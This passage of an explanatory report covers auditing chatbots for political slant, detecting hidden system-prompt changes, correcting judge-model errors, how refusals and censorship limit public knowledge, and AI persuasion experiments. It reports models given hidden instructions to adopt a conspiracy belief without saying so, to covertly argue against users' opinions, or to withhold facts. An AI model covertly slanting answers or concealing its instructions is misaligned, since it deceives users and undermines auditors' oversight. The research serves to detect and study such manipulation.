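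Two teams can get different results even when they use the same questions. In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Phan and colleagues used Anthropic's published questions, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 90%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. A score such as "95% even-handed" is therefore useful mainly for comparing models that the same team tested with the same method.

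Both companies' tests concentrate on American politics, so a good score is no evidence of how a model describes the Chinese government in Chinese. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search. The larger problem is that the tests are voluntary and run by developers who want to appear neutral. A developer that wanted to slant its model on some subject could leave that subject out of its test.

### Detecting a change from the answers alone

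A developer can change a system prompt overnight, and a yearly test would probably miss it. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical method that can detect such a change without access to the model's workings.

The auditor writes a few general questions about politics or religion, asks the model each one several times and saves the answers. Later, the auditor asks them all again. A program converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the numbers for each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. It then mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again, repeating this process many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce groups at least as different as the real batches, the method reports a change.

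To test this, Kröger and Barkett changed the system prompts of several models. In one experiment, the new prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, and to let this belief guide its answers without mentioning it. Although the questions were about politics in general and not about the theory, the method detected 185 of 186 such changes. Across all the experiments, it detected 444 of 454 changes and gave a false alarm in five of 196 cases where the prompt had stayed the same.

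The method is so sensitive that an alarm is not evidence of slant by itself. Even a typing error in the system prompt can set it off, and so can the ordinary updates that developers constantly make to their models. An auditor could partly deal with these updates by asking control questions about cooking or geometry, since those answers would probably change too. A daily monitor would also need a stricter threshold, because a 5% risk of a false alarm each day gives about a 79% chance of at least one in a month.

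Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, and most of their prompts were short and blunt. They could not try the method on the prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" posts because it was never public. If a developer slants a model before its release, auditors have no earlier answers to compare its answers with.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Large audits depend on judge models, which make mistakes. An auditor can estimate how many by having people label a sample of the same answers. In Yang and colleagues' sample of 200, a majority of the three human experts considered 41 answers state-aligned. Claude Opus 4.7, the main judge, flagged 21, and the experts agreed with 18 of those. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 18/21, or 0.86. Its recall, the share of state-aligned answers that it flagged, was 18/41, or 0.44.

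These two figures give a corrected rate:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

In the full audit, Claude flagged 10.9% of the answers, or 109 in every 1,000. With a precision of 0.86, about 94 of those would be state-aligned. If these 94 are 44% of all the state-aligned answers, the total would be about 213 in every 1,000, a true rate of about 21%, which is nearly twice the flagged rate.

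This estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only 41 state-aligned answers. The judge's real recall could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 59%, which alone would put the true rate between about 16% and 31%. The experts also disagreed with one another about many answers, so their majority view is an imperfect standard.

Yang and colleagues also stratified the sample, picking answers to cover every model, language and type of question. Its mix of answers may therefore differ from the full audit's, and precision depends on that mix. Claude wrongly flagged three of the 159 answers that the experts considered clean, or 1.9%. Where slant is common, a few false alarms hardly matter. But Claude flagged only 1.6% of the English answers from Western models, and false alarms could account for all of those. Yang and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, which is reasonable for the audit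 as a whole but not for a group with so little slant.

The second judge, GPT-5.5, had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.46 on the same sample, and it flagged 13.2% of the answers in the full audit. The same correction gives a true rate of about 27%, compared with 21% for the first judge. These figures should be closer if the sample represented the full audit well, so the safest conclusion is that the true rate is probably about twice what the judges flagged.

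Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves, but only if the judge misses the same share of state-aligned answers in each group. Claude missed 17 of the 35 from Chinese models and all six from Western models. This makes the Western models look better than they are, so Yang and colleagues treat Claude's ratio of 3.2 between the two groups' rates as an upper limit. GPT-5.5 missed similar shares from both groups, 19 of 35 and three of six, and its ratio was 1.6.

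### Different, slanted or intended?

Suppose an audit finds that a model calls the Xinjiang camps "training centres" more often in Chinese than in English. One could conclude that the answers differ by language, that the Chinese answers are slanted, or that someone intended the slant. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before.

An auditor can show a difference with just enough answers and a sound statistical test, but showing slant also requires a baseline that a reasonable critic would accept, such as satellite photographs and leaked documents about the camps. People can still dispute the baseline, but they can at least see what it is.

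Intent is much harder to show, because you can't tell from a model's answers why it gives them. Yang and colleagues say their audit can't establish that Chinese regulation causes the framing they found. The cause may instead be the training text, as Ball and Hackemann believe it is when Western models censor themselves in Chinese.

A developer controls post-training, but its choices at that stage can cause a slant it doesn't want or know about. Phan and colleagues cite research by Fulay and colleagues (2024), which found that training models to be truthful also made them lean left.

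Some patterns suggest that a slant is intentional. It may serve a particular interest, or appear just after the owner has complained about an answer. A model's written reasoning may also discuss a fact that its answer omits, as DeepSeek-R1's sometimes did. Finding the instruction itself is stronger evidence. When users found the line about Musk and Trump in Grok's system prompt, it was clear without statistics that someone had intended the result, though it remained unclear who.

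### What access would add

When a developer publishes its system prompt, outsiders can test the model with and without it. Phan and colleagues did this with Anthropic's instructions to Claude on political even-handedness. The instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. An audit that uses a model's programming interface without this prompt therefore measures different behavior from what website users see.

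An auditor would also want to know whether the published prompt is the one in use. The method that Kröger and Barkett adapted was designed for almost this purpose, to test whether a service is running on a particular known prompt. An auditor with access to the same model could run it with the published prompt and compare its answers with those from the public website. Because the method is so sensitive, a mismatch wouldn't prove bad faith, but it would be a good reason to ask the company questions.

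Access to the training data would help auditors locate the source of a slant. Without it, Waight and colleagues could only test what commercial models had memorised. Auditors with full access could search the training data itself, count the questions a developer trained its model to refuse, and read the instructions given to human raters. They could also test the model before and after post-training. If the slant appeared only afterwards, the developer could no longer attribute it to text from the web.

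Researchers can also look for political slant inside a model if its parameters are public. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had three small open models write in the style of members of the US Congress and recorded the models' internal activity as they wrote. A simple formula could predict from that activity how liberal or conservative each politician was. The same formula also predicted the slant of news outlets that the models imitated. The researchers could push the models' writing to the left or right by altering the relevant activity.

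A tool like this could monitor a model's political stance as it writes, including in answers where no single sentence looks biased. But the study covers only the American left and right, so measuring agreement with the Chinese government would require new examples and tests. Outsiders also can't use the tool on a closed model. It might show that a model shifts towards the government's view whenever someone asks about Taiwan, but it couldn't show who wanted the shift. To find that out, an auditor would need the developer's records, such as its instructions to raters or its correspondence with a regulator.

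## What withheld answers do to public knowledge

An audit can measure how often a model withholds an answer, but not how much less people know as a result. Someone who gets a refusal can look elsewhere. China's older internet controls have the same weakness, because people can get past the Great Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes their connection through another country. Research on those controls helps explain how censorship that people can get around can still keep most of them uninformed.

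### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divides Chinese censorship into three kinds. Fear is the threat of punishment, which the government aims mostly at journalists, activists and others with a large audience. Friction makes information slower or more awkward to reach, as when the Great Firewall blocks a website or a company deletes a post. Flooding buries information under other material. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that Chinese government workers write about 448 million distracting social media posts a year under false identities. Flooding is close to manipulation because it works by adding text.

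Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax. People who badly want the information spend time or money to get it, and everybody else reads something easier to find. In surveys, only 3% to 5% of urban residents in China said they used a VPN. According to Roberts's book *Censored* (2018), only about half of the internet users in a 2015 survey knew that the firewall existed and could be bypassed. Those who knew but had never tried mostly said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and few mentioned fear. The people who got past the firewall were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics, so Roberts calls the tax regressive.

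Even small changes in friction seem to matter. Fewer moderators work at weekends, so posts written on a Friday stay up longer. Roberts found that people also discussed sensitive events for longer if the events happened at a weekend, though this may be because weekend protests are bigger. She told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that most internet users are impatient, so making one thing slightly easier to reach than another can have a large effect on what they read.

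### What free access did in Beijing

People might avoid VPNs because of the cost, or because they have little interest in uncensored content. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with students at two universities in Beijing. They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 and set aside 331 who already used tools to get around censorship. Two-thirds of the rest, chosen at random, received 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet through a tool that normally cost $25 a month.

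A random two-thirds of the students were also encouraged to read foreign news. For the first two months, they received newsletters about blocked news sites. The next two months included four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find through the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

Free access alone had very little effect. Only 53% of the students who received nothing else activated the tool, despite six rounds of reminders. By comparison, 86% of a separate group who won a free account on a video site activated it within a week. Among the students who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites. They spent about half their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, where Chen and Yang could not see what they read. The students may have come across some news there, but they didn't browse more in weeks with more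 politically sensitive news.

The newsletters also had no visible effect on reading, but the quizzes increased it. Students with both access and encouragement spent 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times while the quizzes were running. Over the 14 months after the payments stopped, the encouraged students who had activated the tool spent 4.4 minutes a week more than students with access alone. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) reports that the gap grew around the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese media barely covered. The encouraged students spent about nine minutes on the site then, and the others about two.

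This modest amount of reading had clear effects by the end of the experiment. The encouraged students correctly answered about 0.9 more of seven questions about recent events that domestic media had not covered, but they did no better on events it had covered. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale. They were more likely to say they had heard of real protests, but not of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which Chen and Yang had made up, so they probably weren't just claiming to know more.

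Better access to news didn't make every belief more accurate. The encouraged students were more pessimistic about the Chinese stock market, and their forecasts were slightly worse than the other students'. They were also no more likely to say that they had protested or voted in local elections.

Chen and Yang think the students read little foreign news at first because they underestimated its value. Fear is a less likely explanation, because most students used the tool to look at pornography at least once, even though they knew it kept anonymous logs of their browsing. The experiment can't rule out that the quizzes created a habit, but habit alone wouldn't explain why the students also came to trust foreign outlets more and expect more from them.

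### How far the knowledge spread

Censorship would matter less if a few well-informed people told everyone else. Chen and Yang tested this by comparing students whose roommates had received the treatment with students whose roommates hadn't. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, their roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

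That effect is real but not large. The uninformed roommate doesn't know what to ask, so the informed one has to raise the subject, which may feel risky. Chen and Yang also found that informed students tended to assume that others already knew. People with uncensored access also tend to live together. About 75% of the students who already had tools shared a room with another student who had them, compared with 27% of the students without tools.

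Chen and Yang used these results to simulate how many students across the campus would correctly answer a question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies. The question had two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time. If a share *c* of students answers correctly and everyone who doesn't know guesses at random, the share who know the answer is 2*c* − 1. The last column applies this correction.

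| Scenario | Correct answers | Students who know |
|---|---|---|
| Existing access only | 65% | 30% |
| Free access for everyone | 68% | 36% |
| Free access and encouragement for everyone | 98% | 96% |

Opening the internet to every student would therefore inform only about six more in every hundred. Adding encouragement would inform nearly all students, but the simulation doesn't account for how the government might respond. The students attended elite universities, so the figures may not hold for the rest of the country. The treatment increased knowledge most among students from poorer and less connected families, who had fewer other ways to learn about censored events.

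### When a sudden block backfires

Censorship can also prompt people to get around it. Roberts told the commission that she and William Hobbs had studied what happened when China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They counted posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there had to use a VPN or similar tool.

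The block cut the number of daily users in the sample from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining 53% found a way round it. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Once people had a VPN, they could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts in the mainland sample rose more than 600% in a day, and blocked pages on Chinese Wikipedia, including pages about the 1989 crackdown, gained about 160,000 views. The Wikipedia figures are worldwide, so some of those readers may have been outside China.

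Most of these people weren't looking for politics. Almost 80% of the first accounts that the new Twitter users followed belonged to entertainers, athletes and the like. The users wanted to keep doing what they had done the day before, and getting around the block also gave them access to political information. A block is most likely to have this effect when it is sudden, when the blocked service is hard to replace, and when people don't expect punishment for getting around it. China had handled Google more carefully, slowing it down for years before blocking it completely in 2014.

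### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot's refusal is a form of friction. Outside China, getting past it may take only a reworded question or a web search, but the effect on public knowledge depends on how many people bother. Suppose a model has learned to refuse a question in three of every five tries, about the average that Ablove and colleagues found for refusals written by the models themselves. If 1,000 people each ask once, 600 get a refusal. If half of those keep trying until they get an answer, 300 people go without. If only 5% do, 570 go without. More than 5% would probably persist, since rewording a question is much easier than setting up a VPN, but the example shows that an easily bypassed refusal can still leave most people without an answer.

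In China, users may also be afraid to try again, because services can suspend those who keep entering prohibited material.

A visible refusal might instead make people more curious. In one experiment in *Censored*, people who saw a block page when they tried to read an article were more likely to keep reading about its subject, and less likely to support internet regulation afterwards. *Censored* also compares similar social media users who wrote similar posts, where censors removed one user's post and left the other's. Users whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the subject.

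A chatbot's polite refusal is less obviously censorship than a block page, so it probably has a weaker effect. Someone told that the model "can only provide objective information" may conclude that the question was bad.

A refusal on one subject also doesn't disrupt people's habits the way the Instagram block did. A chatbot that won't discuss Tibet can still correct an essay or fix a computer program, so most users have little reason to leave. Banning a whole chatbot is more like blocking Instagram, because an engineer who gets a VPN to use ChatGPT for programming can then ask it about 1989. But China began blocking ChatGPT three months after its launch, when few people could have come to depend on it, and Chinese replacements soon appeared. The ban therefore probably drove fewer people to VPNs than a new ban would today.

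### People who never ask

A refusal can prompt someone to search only if they have asked the question. The Beijing students learned about censored events partly because a newspaper's front page showed them headlines they hadn't looked for. They then began to spend more time on Wikipedia, and Chen and Yang suspect they were looking up similar past events. A chatbot mostly answers what people ask, and a student who has never heard of the Sitong Bridge protest won't ask about it.

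Refusals can do only limited harm if people don't look for the withheld information. Students given only free access could look up almost anything on Google, yet they knew no more about recent censored events than students without access. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that discusses every subject wouldn't inform people who never ask about the sensitive ones. The American Economic Association quotes Yang's advice to opponents of censorship: "We need to tell people where to look."

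When people ask a chatbot about a broad topic, the answer can include facts they weren't looking for. A pupil who asks for a list of Nobel Peace Prize winners for a school essay may not be interested in Chinese politics, but a complete list includes Liu Xiaobo, and a sentence about why he won may lead the pupil to ask more. If the model refuses to finish the list, the pupil at least knows that something is wrong. If the model leaves Liu out, or its training data didn't mention him, the list looks complete and the pupil has no reason to look further.

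Gaps in what a model has learned may therefore keep more knowledge from the public than the same number of refusals would. These gaps are also likely to occur in groups, since a model trained mainly on the censored Chinese web may lack information about many protests. A web search can fill such a gap, but only if the service runs one and the pages it finds aren't censored too.

### Restrictions that travel with a model

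Liu and colleagues observe that information controls used to apply only within a country's borders, because a government could compel only companies within its reach. But a restriction trained into a model's parameters remains wherever the model is used. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and build a product on it. Liu and colleagues measured the extra reluctance about China even in open-weight models, but they could not tell how much of it came from the parameters and how much from the services through which they used the models.

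When a model withholds an answer, people in other countries can open Wikipedia, read a newspaper or try another chatbot. If they know what to look for, one restricted model among many usually delays them by only a few seconds.

The Beijing experiment is a reason for some caution, since most of those students had free alternatives and didn't use them. But they had grown up with a censored internet and expected little from foreign news. A student in Canada has probably heard of Tiananmen at school or on television, and is more likely to find a refusal to discuss it strange. The loss of knowledge should be larger where the government also blocks other sources or little has been written in the local language.

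People are also less likely to look elsewhere when the restricted model is hidden inside another product. If a school's homework helper runs on Qwen under another name, a pupil who gets a refusal has no particular reason to suspect that it is political. The company that built the helper would first have to think of testing it on Chinese history. It could then train the refusals away, or give the model documents about events it never learned.

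## What slanted answers do to public opinion

How far a slanted model shifts public opinion depends on how many people ask it about public affairs and how much its answers change their minds. Surveys give a fair idea of how many people ask. Experiments have produced very different estimates of how much the answers change minds, depending mainly on whether the person was discussing the subject anyway.

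### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of American adults use chatbots, but most of those users don't get news from them. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports on an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. Only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives similar figures for dozens of countries. In a given week, 10% of people used a chatbot for news, up from 7% the year before, and 1% called AI their main source.

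Fewer people ask chatbots about elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, puts the share at 8% of American adults a few weeks before the November vote. Of that group, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate, or about 3% of all adults (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that some chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong.

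Conversation logs also suggest that politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

These numbers may understate chatbots' influence, because people also use them to judge other sources. Of the Americans who used chatbots for election information, 71% were checking something they had read or heard elsewhere. Among people who use chatbots for news, a third ask them how reliable a news source is, and this use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom. A slanted model could therefore lead its users to distrust a newspaper that would have corrected it. Fewer people check the chatbot's own answers. In 27 countries, 9% of people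 used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original articles.

Chatbot use is concentrated in a few products. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. These figures add up to more than twice the share who use any chatbot, so the average user has tried at least two. They cover use for any purpose, and the shares for political questions may differ.

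### What one persuasive conversation can do

Chatbots can be very persuasive when people argue with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with a model about something non-political.

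The models moved people about 13 points towards the position they argued for. The table shows how the human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

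The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the model that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place. The last row compares them with AI in the second experiment only, while the other rows use AI's average across the experiments. In the first experiment, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.

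AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. A model limited to the debaters' length and speed did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's opinions shifted.

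Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to hear falsehoods, so the results don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. But they give no sign that ordinary readers notice false claims and discount them.

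The effect extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted people again, a median of ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

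### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Few people choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot, so Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot inserts arguments into its answers during ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the researchers' own chatbot for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more weeks.

During those eight weeks, one group had the version that quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income. Everyone else had an unaltered version, and at the end some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

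| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Plausible range for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The quiet version had few chances to present arguments about the policy, which came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Forty percent of users never encountered the policy.

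The argument's rarity explains only part of the small effect. Among users who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. A passing mention probably persuades people only weakly. The sentences that named the policy totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

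This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could add a line to a system prompt and steadily shift the opinions of millions of people without their noticing. The company might also lose customers if it tried. Users of the quiet version rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages during the study.

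The gap between 1 point and 21 points somewhat exaggerates the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the 21 points just after the conversation, when such effects are largest, but many users of the quiet version had not seen an argument for days or weeks. Among users who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the quiet effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive because users selected themselves into that group.

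### When the user raises the subject

A chatbot that slants its answers about Tibet doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, because users raise it themselves. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test, before their main experiment, that is closer to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give some of them a favourable view of it and the others a balanced account.

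The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. That is about five times the effect of the eight weeks of quiet argument and almost half the effect of the open conversation. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. Most people already have their own experience of social media, so the chatbot wasn't telling them about an unfamiliar subject.

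In the experiments on whether users notice slant, the biased autocomplete and the partisan versions of GPT-3.5 also moved people's opinions in the direction of the slant. In all these cases, the task made people engage with the slanted material.

A controlling actor would probably gain more from slanting answers to political questions than from bringing up politics uninvited. Political questions are a small share of all conversations, but the people who ask them want an answer. However, these people also tend to follow the news closely, and Velez and colleagues point out that politically engaged people are usually the hardest to persuade.

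### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments tested false answers like a chatbot's description of the tanks near Tiananmen Square as a parade. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued about basic income, a policy on which reasonable people disagree. Someone who believes the parade answer may keep believing it until something contradicts it. Opinions on basic income may drift back sooner, because people keep hearing arguments about work and welfare from other sources.

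Slanted answers could also have larger effects on unfamiliar subjects. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, but most participants still had an opinion, and the chatbot argued against it. Someone who has never heard of the Sitong Bridge protest has no opinion to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this idea. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

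Eight weeks is also much shorter than the years people may spend using a chatbot. Seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the quiet effect was growing, although few users had encountered the argument for most of that time. A rough estimate of how much it might grow assumes that each month of use adds the same amount to the effect and that a fixed share of the accumulated effect fades each month. If the effect fades from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 17% fades each month.

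For the effect to reach 1 point after two months, each month would have to add about 0.55 points. The total would level off at about 3 points, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, however many years the user continued. The real figure could be close to zero, since the 1 point is uncertain. It could also be higher if changes in opinion fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, because the part that lasts would keep building up.

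Velez and colleagues also used only a system prompt with restrained instructions, and training a model specifically to persuade can make it more effective. A developer could instead give a model a general lean to the left or right, which would affect many more conversations but also give auditors many more chances to detect the lean.

### From individual shifts to public opinion

If 30% of a country's adults use a slanted model that raises support for a policy among them by 1 percentage point, support in the whole country rises by 0.3 points. In a referendum where everyone votes, three voters in every thousand would switch sides. The gap between the sides would change by 0.6 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

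That wouldn't matter in a vote won by ten points, but it could decide a very close one. In the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden won Georgia by about 0.24 points. Velez and colleagues likewise consider their own result small but large enough to matter in a close election.

The table applies the same multiplication to other combinations of reach and effect.

| People affected | Share of adults | Shift among them | Shift in the whole public |
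|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a model with 30% reach | 30% | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| Americans who use chatbots for election information | 8% | 1 point | 0.08 points |
| Americans who want a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate | 3.2% | 21 points | 0.7 points |
| Americans who use chatbots for election information | 8% | 21 points | 1.7 points |

The figures in the last two rows are far too high for a real election. They are based on the assumptions that everyone in the group uses the same slanted model and has a long, openly persuasive conversation with it, and that a choice of candidate is as easy to change as an opinion on basic income. But the table shows that a small group having persuasive conversations could matter more than a large group exposed to passing remarks.

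A shift of 0.3 points in one direction can change average opinion more than larger random mistakes, which push people in different directions and mostly cancel out. If a chatbot's errors push each user about 10 points in a random direction, the average opinion of a million users moves by about 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points. If the chatbot instead pushes every user 1 point in the same direction, the average moves by 1 point, however many users there are. Similarly, Condorcet's jury theorem, on the reliability of large electorates, fails when voters' errors have a common source.

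### Does competition protect the public?

One model's slant can cancel another's if they lean in opposite directions. Ball and Hackemann argue for preventing monopolies partly for this reason. They doubt that any single model can be completely neutral, and compare the market for models with journalism, where readers come closer to a balanced view because they can choose among many outlets. They also warn that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, dominate the market and that high costs keep new competitors out.

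The protection depends on how similar the models' slants are. Suppose model *i* has a share *wᵢ* of users and a slant *sᵢ*, which may lean either way. Each slant has the same variance *σ*², and any two have a correlation *r*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. The average slant that the public receives is the sum of *wᵢsᵢ*. Let *H* be the sum of the squared shares, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. The shares add up to 1, so the products of different models' shares add up to 1 − *H*, and

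variance of the average slant = *σ*²[*H* + *r*(1 − *H*)] = *σ*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)*H*]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of this variance, gives the typical size of the average slant. The table shows it as a percentage of its value for a single model.

| Market | *H* | Unrelated slants (*r* = 0) | Partly shared slants (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
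| One model with 60%, four with 10% each | 0.40 | 63% | 84% |
| American chatbots, in proportion to Pew's figures | 0.23 | 48% | 78% |
| Five equal models | 0.20 | 45% | 77% |
| Twenty equal models | 0.05 | 22% | 72% |

Five equal competitors more than halve the typical slant if their slants are unrelated, but reduce it by less than a quarter if *r* is 0.5. At that value of *r*, 71% of the typical slant would remain even with an unlimited number of models. The American row may also understate *H*, because Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. If Copilot and ChatGPT had exactly the same slant, *H* would rise to 0.34.

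Nobody seems to have measured *r*. It is probably well above zero on some subjects, because developers train their models on much of the same web text, including the state media that makes several companies' models more favourable to China when they answer in Chinese. The consistency scores from Phan and colleagues don't help estimate *r*, because they don't show which side each model favoured.

The formula applies to slants that are equally likely to lean either way. If every model has the same fixed lean, the public gets that lean in full, and adding competitors does not reduce it.

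Competition helps most when a single company slants its own model. The company's share of users limits the effect on the public, so a slant in Grok would matter much less in the United States than the same slant in ChatGPT. Competition helps least when a government regulates every model in its market. China has many competing chatbots, but all must satisfy the same regulator.

The average slant can also be zero while everyone gets slanted answers, if half the public uses a model that leans left and the other half uses one that leans equally far right. People might choose the model that agrees with them, as many newspaper readers do with newspapers, and competition would then tend to divide the public. Having tried two chatbots helps people only if they ask both the same question and notice that the answers differ.

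### Can people learn to resist?

Ball and Hackemann also recommend teaching people about slanted models. They cite studies in which short lessons in media literacy made people better at detecting misinformation. That skill should help against false statements, but less against a slanted answer whose facts are all correct.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about persuasion. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political subjects with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short notice that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue.

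The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. That figure averages the percentage reductions across subjects and styles of argument. In raw points, the warning reduced the average change of about 8 points by about 2, or about a quarter. The two averages weight the subjects differently, so it is safer to say the warning reduced the change by between a quarter and a half.

Telling people which way the model would argue didn't work significantly better than the general warning. This helps teachers, who can't know in advance how every model will be slanted. The general warning also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it made people resist accurate arguments as much as misleading ones, so it could still have a downside.

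This result is more encouraging than that of the biased autocomplete experiment, where warnings made no difference. One possible reason is that a person in a debate can anticipate an argument and think of a reply, whereas someone accepting a suggested phrase is busy writing. If so, warnings may be less effective against everyday slant than against open persuasion.

A government or company that slants its own model has little reason to display such a warning, so schools, journalists or rival companies would have to provide it. People would then need to remember the warning for months or years, but participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments read it in the same session as the conversation.
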